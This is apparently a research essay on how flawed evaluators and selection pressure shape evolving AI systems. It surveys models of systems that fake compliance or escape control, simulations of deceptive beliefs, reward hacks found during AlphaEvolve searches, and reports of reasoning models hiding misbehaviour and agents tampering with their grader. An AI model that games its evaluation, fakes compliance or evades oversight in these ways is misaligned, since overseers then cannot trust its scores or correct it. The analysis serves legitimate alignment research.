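### Searching harder for the wrong target

The agents in the simulated market couldn't search for improvements, but many newer systems can. Lo and Zhao model a lineage that creates several variants of its behavior in each generation, keeps the one an evaluator prefers, and continues learning from that variant. Their theorem covers the case where the evaluator has the wrong target.

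Suppose the fastest-growing behavior is to take a certain action 60 percent of the time. A small adapted lineage already does this. A second lineage takes the action 40 percent of the time and generates variants to improve, but its evaluator selects those closer to 70 percent. Lo and Zhao prove that this lineage approaches 70 percent exactly as fast as it would have approached a correct target. Trying more variants speeds it up but does not correct the error.

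In this example, the lineage starts at 40 percent and passes the right answer, 60 percent, as it moves toward the wrong one, 70 percent. If learning closes a tenth of the remaining distance per generation, the lineage reaches 60 percent after about ten generations. With one variant per generation that can close up to half the distance, it typically gets there in about three, so more search leaves less time to notice the problem and stop. The lineage's true growth regret falls from 0.081 to zero, then rises toward 0.023, while the evaluator measures steady improvement throughout. The lineage still ends up better off than it started, because 70 percent is closer to 60 percent than 40 percent is.

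The population as a whole can still recover, since in this model the evaluator guides only the search. Actual growth determines how many copies each lineage leaves, and the adapted lineage grows faster. In the long run, the population's regret shrinks at twice the rate R, where R is the regret of a lineage that has settled on the wrong target. The half-life of the population's regret is therefore

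**ln 2 / (2R)**

The factor of two arises because regret near the optimum grows with the square of the distance from it. If the share of mistaken copies halves, the population's average behavior is half as far from the optimum and its regret is about a quarter as large.

| Evaluator's target (true optimum 0.60) | R | Half-life of the population's regret | Time for the adapted lineage to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half |
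|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0226 | about 15 generations | about 400 generations |
| 0.62 | 0.00084 | about 410 generations | about 11,000 generations |

A small error lasts longer than a large one because it barely slows the mistaken lineage's growth, but growth may be a poor measure of harm. If the target is 0.62 when it should be 0.60, two more copies in every hundred take the action than should. If the action is sending a private document to the wrong person, those two copies could do a lot of harm.

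The half-lives describe the final stage of recovery, after the adapted lineage has become common. The last column shows how much longer the earlier stage can take. If no adapted lineage exists, the population never recovers, because the model has no mutation that could create one. The model also assumes a very large population. In a population of 20, like those in the simulated market, a lineage with a tiny advantage could easily die out by chance.

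Real systems often lack the independent check that saves the population in this example. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score an agent receives as feedback also determines whether it becomes a parent. The archive kept the honest agent from disappearing, but nothing in the loop would have made its descendants more common than the cheating agent's.

### Does every finite evaluation distort behavior?

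*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, March 2026) argues that distortion is unavoidable. Its model adapts an economics result about employees who neglect the parts of a job their employer can't measure.

In the model, an agent's work has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent has a limited budget of effort. More effort improves a quality, with diminishing returns. Its behavior partly follows the evaluation and partly follows what the designer really wants. With s as the share that follows the evaluation, w as a quality's true value and r as the reward for it, the agent behaves as if the quality were worth

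**s r + (1 − s) w** if the evaluation covers it, and **(1 − s) w** if it doesn't.

At the agent's preferred allocation, one more unit of effort is worth the same to the agent on every quality. The evaluation rewards only the measured qualities, so the agent shifts effort toward them until diminishing returns make the value of extra effort equal again. The designer's ideal allocation is unique, so any shift away from it makes the work worse.

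Suppose an assistant's answers should be correct and clear, and both qualities matter equally, but the evaluation measures only correctness. Suppose also that each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the total effort is 100, and the reward for correctness equals its true value.

| Share of behavior that follows the evaluation | Effort on correctness and clarity | Loss of true value |
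|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 and 50 | none |
| 10% | 55 and 45 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 80 and 20 | 5% |
| 90% | 99 and 1 | 23% |

Some distortion appears whenever the share is above zero, but it can be negligible. The theorem establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size, which has to be measured.

The argument also proves less than the paper's title suggests. Wang and Huang state their assumption broadly, as covering any evaluation that reports fewer numbers than the work has qualities, but their proof assumes that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. Suppose an evaluator reports a single number, the true value of correctness plus the true value of clarity. An agent that maximizes this number will still split its effort equally between the two. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score loses information. This is true, but losing information doesn't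 necessarily push an agent in the wrong direction. The distortion comes from weighting the qualities wrongly. Nearly every score does this in practice, but that is because of how well people can build evaluators, and it doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

Another assumption is that effort on one quality does nothing for the others. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more correct and clearer, clarity improves even though nobody measures it. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the distortion but say, without a full proof, that some will remain. In the token market, by contrast, saving tokens made the unmeasured quality worse. A developer therefore needs to know how many qualities are unmeasured and whether they improve or worsen as the measured ones improve.

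The model's second main result concerns agents with many tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own tests, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, 4 tools give at least 7 qualities, 20 give 115, and 100 give 2,575. A developer who can run three tests per tool can test every quality with 4 tools, but only 52 percent of them with 20 tools and 12 percent with 100. Every quality counts equally in these percentages, so they may exaggerate the problem if the most valuable qualities are among those tested.

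Wang and Huang also conjecture that only agents above some level of capability will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. The GenProg case suggests that an evaluation can fail in a simpler way, well below that level. Blind edits produced the program that deleted the answer files, and that program had almost no capability.

### Motives that selection can't distinguish

Even when a criterion favors the behavior people want, it doesn't determine why a system behaves that way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers coding agents that earn reward for passing tests, some of which are faulty. One agent might want the reward itself. Another might want power later and pass the tests so its developers will deploy it. A third might have a collection of habits, such as writing the expected answers into its code. All of them pass the faulty tests, so training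 favors them equally.

An agent that wants power and one that acts from habit could behave very differently once deployed. The first might try to disable oversight, while the second might go on much as before. An agent that wanted only what its developers intended would sometimes fail a faulty test, so the flawed criterion selects against the motive they hoped for. That motive could still survive, since training rarely pushes an AI to the highest possible score and its earlier training also shapes it. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI's own reflection, which the model leaves out, might be the main source of its motives.

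### Who notices and who can correct it

Almost all the evidence above comes from designer-set selection. That includes the simulated market, where the researchers set the payment rules and the agents never traded with one another. Pilgrim and colleagues compare it to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The simulated market is therefore weak evidence against distributed selection, because a real customer who got nine wrong answers out of ten from an arithmetic service would probably stop paying for it.

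A designer's advantage is being able to fix an error quickly once somebody notices it. Sims and Ofria each changed one rule, and the change applied to the whole population at once. But the errors were hard to notice, because in most of these cases the score looked excellent. People found the problem by watching the creatures, reading the code or seeing some other number change unexpectedly.

Distributed selection doesn't rely on any one person to notice that the criterion is wrong. If a tenth of buyers check their answers and pay for accuracy, they can keep an accurate lineage alive while everyone else buys cheap answers. In Lo and Zhao's example with a target of 0.70, an adapted lineage that starts as a tenth of the population reaches half in about 100 generations, compared with about 400 if it starts at 1 in 10,000. This works only if some buyers can recognize a bad answer. When none of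 them can, as with a hidden security flaw in a program, they are all likely to make the same mistake, and no one has the authority to change the rule for everyone.

The evidence favors a designer for errors that show up on inspection, and distributed selection for errors that some users can detect but the designer can't. It doesn't show that either can handle errors nobody checks for.

An extension of the simulated market could test this directly. Suppose 20 buyers each pay 100 units per answer, minus 0.1 per token. Only one buyer checks the answers, and it deducts 500 units for each wrong one. In the distributed version, each buyer keeps or replaces an agent according to its own payments. In the central version, a designer selects every agent using the average of all 20 buyers' payments. The buyers' preferences are the same in both versions, so any difference in results comes from how selection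 combines them.

The accuracy and token use that the two markets ended with give a rough prediction of what an agent would earn per answer.

| Who pays | Accurate agent (94% correct, 443 tokens) | Cheap agent (10% correct, 160 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer who doesn't check | 55.7 | 84.0 |
| The buyer who checks | 25.7 | −366.0 |
| The average of all 20 buyers | 54.2 | 61.5 |

If selection uses the averaged score, the cheap agent wins everywhere and the accurate one should die out. Separate payments let the accurate agent keep one of the 20 buyers, while the cheap agent wins the other 19. Halfway through, the experimenters could start letting every buyer check answers, then count the rounds until accuracy recovers. The population with separate payments would already have an accurate lineage to copy, while the one with the averaged score would have to wait for rewriting to produce one.

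A fair test also needs a designer who does more than take an average. In a third version, the designer could inspect a sample of answers every five rounds and rewrite the score, with the inspections coming out of the same budget. The experimenters could then make errors harder to spot, first for the designer and then for the buyers, and see when each version stops recovering.

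## What makes a criterion more robust

A designer who inspects a sample of answers can correct a bad score only if the inspection catches what the score misses. Researchers have also proposed changing the tests during a run, looking for loopholes before it starts, selecting less aggressively and penalizing bad behavior. A remedy that helps in combination with others can do harm by itself.

### Better evaluators and changing tests

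Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tested several remedies on simulated populations of AI systems. Each system holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, a signal for how much it helps the system on a test and a true value for how much good it does in use. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, whether or not the system intends to deceive.

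Each test question activates some of a system's beliefs, and the system's fitness F is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly the questions activate them. The program then draws parents at random, with chances proportional to

**e^(βF)**

where β sets the strength of selection. If two systems score 0.5 and 0.3, the better one gets 1.2 times as many offspring on average when β is 1, and 20 times as many when β is 15.

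In the simplest version, the accuracy of the test mattered much more than the strength of selection. When signal and true value were unrelated, populations ended with a mean true value of about −0.03, and 35 percent of their beliefs were deceptive, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. When signal and true value matched perfectly, mean true value reached 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs remained. Changing the strength of selection, β, moved mean true value only between 0.17 and 0.23. Final test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 however accurate the test was, so a developer who saw only the scores couldn't have told a useless test from a perfect one.

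Later versions drew beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. Benign and deceptive beliefs both had an average signal of 0.7, but their average true values were 0.7 and −0.7, respectively. Under strong selection (β = 15), letting systems also pick up new beliefs by mutation raised the final score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, the mean true value fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection grew stronger.

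Eicher then compared several interventions with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation. One changed the test as the population evolved, removing redundant questions and adding questions about beliefs that were common in successful systems or that the existing questions covered poorly. Another gradually raised the correlation between signal and true value, to represent an evaluator learning to tell good beliefs from bad.

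| Intervention | Change in test score | Change in true value | Change in share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | +0.150 | not listed | not listed |
| Changing test only | no clear change | −0.060 | not listed |
| Improving evaluator only | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| All three together | no clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Changing the test alone made things worse. Improving the evaluator reduced deception but lowered test scores, which Eicher calls "an economically destructive choice". That seems too harsh, because the old scores included credit for deceptive beliefs, so a lower score on a more accurate test doesn't mean the systems got worse.

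Combining the interventions gave the best results. Eicher concludes that all three measures improved, but only true value and deception did, because the test score didn't measurably change (−0.006, p = 0.554). Mutation probably helped by supplying new beliefs, since even a better evaluator can only choose among existing ones. Eicher didn't test the interventions in pairs, so the changing test may have contributed little. The simulation also omits the hardest step, which is working out how to improve the evaluator. The program simply raises a correlation, but a developer would have to find a way to do that.

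### Looking for loopholes before and during a run

The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied had help finding loopholes before they started a search. An AI assistant turned their description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluation function. The mathematicians could test both in a sandbox and look at the resulting scores and pictures before starting a search that might run for days. A critique agent, prompted with descriptions of reward hacks that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen, also checked the setup for similar loopholes.

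The critique agent was good at spotting common problems, but new hacks still appeared during the searches. One candidate program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. A check based on past hacks will often miss new ones, and a language model that rewrites code can invent them.

Users caught these hacks by examining the mathematical objects that the programs built, often as pictures, and by adding metrics to cross-check the main score, such as the best score among candidates that broke no rules. One typical participant started with short runs, stopped to revise the setup, and moved to multi-day runs only after several rounds.

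Closing loopholes in a score can leave the search with less guidance. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting only complete solutions didn't show AlphaEvolve whether it was getting closer, so the team discussed partial credit. Suppose the score is the number of cuts plus a penalty of 2 for every percent of edges missed, and lower is better. Five cuts that miss 1 percent of the edges score 7 and lose to six cuts that slice them all. But five cuts that miss 0.1 percent score 5.2 and win, although they don't solve the problem. A larger penalty shrinks this loophole but also makes the score less helpful as a guide. If the user tracks complete solutions separately, the search can use partial credit while the user trusts only the stricter number.

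Bäuerle and colleagues didn't compare these users with others who lacked the critique agent, so nobody knows how many hacks it prevented. They acknowledge that the evidence for their diagnostic tools is limited. Their participants also had generous computing budgets, which made it easy to stop and restart. Mathematicians can usually recognize a false solution on inspection, whereas bad financial advice may look sensible for years.

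### Benchmarks and AI judges

A person can't inspect thousands of candidates, so a developer may rely on benchmark scores or ask a language model to judge the candidates. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a reason for caution about benchmark scores. Hong tested six recent models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

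In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of these tests, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They explain that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

A language model judge may favor its own style, but this bias doesn't always distort selection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates correctly. If all the candidates come from the judge's own model, much of the bias may cancel out. The bias distorts selection when some candidates resemble the judge's style more than others. For example, if a judge adds 2 points to anything in its own style, a rewrite in that style that deserves 7 will beat a human-written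 prompt that deserves 8. Repeated selection would then favor the judge's style at the expense of quality.

Wahi describes a similar failure in a system that looked for defects. A change to the system's prompt made its explanations use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Wahi concludes that developers need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they are optimizing.

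Human judges don't automatically make a criterion robust. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) applies replicator dynamics to a simple model of training from human feedback. In this model, training produces aligned behavior under ideal conditions but rewards misaligned behavior if the judge's choices are biased.

A developer can also combine several judges. Suppose one candidate gets scores of 9, 9 and 3 from three judges, and another gets 6, 6 and 7. The first has the higher average, but a cautious developer who ranks by the lowest score would choose the second. Ranking this way makes it harder for a candidate to win by exploiting one judge's weakness. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which studies similar pessimistic selection rules, notes that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Judges built on the same language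 model probably share many weaknesses, so adding more of them may not help much.

### Limits on selection strength

A designer who can't remove an evaluator's errors can choose a selection rule that relies less on the evaluator. One such rule is quantilization, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines formally. A quantilizer draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of what a base process would normally produce, instead of taking the highest-scoring option.

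An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this can help. A system gives one of three answers, A, B or C. The score is useful for comparing A with B, but it overrates C, which is rare and bad.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

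The next table compares ways of choosing an answer. "Best of 4" means generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Selection rule | Chance of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2% | 0.74 |
| Random draw from the top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| Random draw from the top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| Always the highest-scoring answer | 100% | 0.40 |

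The top half of the system's output consists of all the C answers (2 percent of the total) and enough A answers to make up the other 48 percent. A random draw from that half therefore gives C only 4 percent of the time and never gives B. In general, quantilization can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1/q. If a disastrous answer has a one-in-a-million chance and q is 0.01, the chance rises to at most one in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap with a single rotten one in it. However, a quantilizer that draws from a bad base process will often give bad results.

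*Embedded Agency* also warns that selecting from a smaller top fraction seems to improve results until they fail, possibly suddenly. In the example, average quality peaks when q is about one half and is worse than with no selection when q is below about 6 percent. The average score keeps rising as q shrinks, so the designer can't use it to decide where to stop.

When selection is repeated in an evolving population, a gentle rule delays C's takeover but does not prevent it. Suppose the three answers are variants in a population, and the designer makes exact copies of the top half in each generation. The share of C doubles from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent, then reaches 100 percent in the sixth generation. Average quality rises to 0.88 in the first generation, falls back to its starting level by the fourth and ends at 0.40. To keep the original guarantee, the designer would have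 to draw from the original population every time, and so lose the gains that accumulate over generations.

Agents that design their own successors may not give them the same selection rule. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successors quantilize. This matters less for AlphaEvolve, whose selection rule is separate from the candidates, than for an agent that can rewrite its own selection procedure.

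Recent experiments support weaker selection as a partial remedy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The more candidates the system chose among, the more it favored those whose predicted scores were too optimistic. With 75 candidates, a random draw weighted toward higher scores, much like the one Eicher's simulation uses to pick parents, gave better outcomes than always taking the top candidate. But selection that was too weak ignored useful information, and no single strength was best on both performance measures for every type of prediction error.

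*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that as optimization gets stronger, the measured reward and the true reward often rise together at first, then move in opposite directions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a substitute goal will cause a catastrophe unless the designer conveys an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, however little information the designer conveys, there is some substitute goal that improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, though the theorem doesn't show how to find that goal.

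One practical check is to grade a sample of the highest-scoring candidates by hand. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how well a candidate's rank by score matches its true usefulness, especially at the top of the ranking. In the three-answer example, the score matches quality across most of the system's output and is wrong only at the very top, so a random sample of all the answers could easily miss the error.

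Weaker selection also has a drawback when the evaluator is right. If the score is the exact size of a mathematical object and the program has checked the object, passing over the largest object gains nothing. Capping fitness, as Harris suggests for objective tasks, has a similar drawback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reducing optimization pressure doesn't make an unreliable score reliable, so it recommends combining limits on that pressure with changes to the score itself.

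### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A designer can also penalize systems that behave badly by reducing how much they are copied. Lo and Zhao, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that this penalty can backfire if it is too strong. Their model has four types of system. Self-directed systems put all their resources into copying themselves. Compliant systems spend some of those resources on serving people. Fakers are self-directed but spend resources on looking compliant, and escapers spend resources on copying themselves outside human control.

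Let π be the share of its copies that a system loses when the evaluator judges it self-directed, and ε the evaluator's error rate. Compliance costs a share c of a system's copies, and k is the cost of faking or escaping, whichever is cheaper. Compliant systems grow fastest only when

**c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (k − c) / (ε(1 − c))**

In Lo and Zhao's example, the evaluator is wrong 10 percent of the time. Complying reduces growth by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

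| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faker | Escaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. If the penalty is smaller, ignoring people is still worthwhile. If it is larger, faking compliance works better, because the evaluator mistakenly penalizes some compliant systems but never penalizes fakers.

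A more accurate evaluator widens the range of penalties that work. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, any penalty above 0.11 works, including the maximum, but if it rises to 30 percent, none does. Putting fakers at a greater disadvantage also helps. Once that disadvantage exceeds 19 percent, compliance beats faking even under the maximum penalty. Changing the tests might achieve this if fakers had to keep adapting to new questions.

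The upper limit on the penalty depends heavily on the assumption that the evaluator never catches fakers. If it penalized fakers as often as it mistakenly penalizes compliant systems, compliance would beat faking at any penalty, because both would face the same losses and compliance takes less effort. A developer should therefore find out how often the evaluator catches fakers before increasing the penalty.

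Lo and Zhao cite evidence that penalties can encourage concealment. When researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehavior instead of giving it up. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These cases show that faking and tampering happen, but they don't provide values for the costs in the model. Blocking an action outright, instead of penalizing it, can avoid the problem if the system can't get around the block.

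### Who keeps selection accurate over time

Even a well-designed penalty needs somebody to keep evaluating the systems, and careful evaluation costs money. Lo and Zhao examine this problem by looking at how people help AI systems after failures. Copies in one lineage may share weights and data centers, so one fault can stop them all. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helping people insures the lineage against such faults.

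The value of this insurance depends on how accurately people choose which copies to restore. Suppose such failures happen in 2 percent of AI generations, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, and a lineage can't recover by itself. If people restore only the copies that helped, 20 percent of copies help in the fastest-growing lineage. Selection favors lineages that never help unless people restore more than about 86 percent of helpful copies and fewer than 14 percent of the others. If lineages can restore themselves at least a fifth as well as people can, selection favors lineages that never help, however accurately people choose.

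The benefits of careful evaluation also reach people who don't pay for it. Suppose each of 100 companies can spend 2 on evaluation, and each company's evaluation improves AI systems slightly, which is worth 0.05 to every company. If all of them evaluate, each gains 5 and spends 2. But any company that stops saves 2 and loses only 0.05, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. If they all stop, each loses the net gain of 3.

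Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good. In Lo and Zhao's model, careful evaluation disappears if everyone shares its benefits equally. It can survive if evaluators keep enough of the benefit, but usually only if enough people already evaluate. With too few evaluators, selection doesn't favor helpful AI systems, so there is no benefit to keep. The model treats careful evaluation as an inherited trait, which makes the change slow. Companies can copy one another's cost-cutting much faster, but governments, which the model leaves out, can fund or require evaluation.

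To restrict AI, people also need to be able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao assume that the strongest penalty people can impose depends on how much of this independence they keep. Suppose AI failures occur in one human generation out of ten and independence reduces growth by 30 percent. Selection among humans then favors keeping a third of full independence. If full independence would allow a penalty of 0.5, people can impose only about 0.17, which is too little to make compliance worthwhile when it means a 20 percent loss. More reliable AI lowers the maximum penalty further, because people have less reason to prepare for failures.

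Good behavior can also fade once restrictions end. If people then support all systems equally, compliance is only a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is 5 percent per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation. A population that starts with 99 compliant systems for every self-directed one would still be 88 percent compliant then, but only 37 percent compliant after another 50 AI generations. A check soon after the restrictions ended could therefore be very misleading.

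Lo and Zhao's simulations show a similar delay. In three cases, the share of helpful behavior averaged at least 87 percent during the first human generation after restrictions ended, but its long-run level was between 20 and 48 percent.

Continuing rewards can prevent this decline. If helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, and people reward 90 percent of helpful copies and 10 percent of the others, a reward worth 12.5 percent of normal growth offsets the loss, and selection then favors systems that always help. Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Selection favored enough help to sustain human population growth in only 2.4 percent of them without regular rewards, and in 36.4 percent with a reward of 20 percent. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts, but the size of the difference suggests that restrictions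 alone are a weak long-term plan.

### Which remedies each position can use

A designer who controls copying can use all these remedies, because they can change the test, soften selection or adjust a penalty for the whole population. The public-good problem is also smaller, because a company that owns the systems gets much of the benefit of evaluating them. But the company still has little reason to pay for finding harms to outsiders. In the example of the harassing debt collector, the borrowers gain most from a careful check, but the lender would have to pay for it.

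Under distributed selection, nobody can tell buyers to choose at random from the top half of the market. Buyers who check different things partly make up for this. But distributed selection is the most exposed to free riding, where buyers rely on others to do the evaluation. A shared auditor, perhaps funded by an industry fee, could help by publishing its results and leaving the choice to buyers. Penalties need an authority that can reach every copy, which a market alone doesn't provide.

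Developers who learn the criterion from human judgments can add new judges and situations, and keep collecting judgments after deployment. Continued feedback directly counters erosion because it keeps rewarding good conduct, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share.

Quality-diversity search slows the spread of an overrated variant, and its archive can also make a better evaluator more useful. In Eicher's simulation, mutation supplied the alternatives that the improved evaluator selected from. An archive could supply some alternatives immediately, including variants that the old score had underrated. But if the evaluator has the same flaw in every cell, the archive will collect many different examples of that flaw.

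### What tests on trained models would need to measure

The results from Eicher and from Lo and Zhao come from simulations and theory, and neither paper tests its main predictions on trained models. The robot experiments used trained models but selected among candidate actions rather than breeding from the winners over many generations. The critique agent ran on real searches, but there was no comparison group.

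A population of coding agents would be a good place to start, because researchers could select agents with one set of tests and measure their true quality with a separate, hidden set and human code review. To test whether Eicher's combination needs all three parts, they could run eight versions of the experiment, one for each combination of having or not having mutation, tests that change, and an evaluator that improves. The hidden tests should never affect which agents are copied, since the population would otherwise adapt to them too.

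Researchers could use the same population to test the penalty range. They would first have to estimate how much performance agents lose by following a rule and how much effort faking compliance takes, because Lo and Zhao's predictions depend on the difference between the two. They could then run weak, moderate and strong penalties with evaluators of known accuracy and count honest and faked compliance separately. Finally, they could remove the penalties and keep the population evolving for at least 100 generations, since the 99-to-1 example shows that little might change in the first 50.
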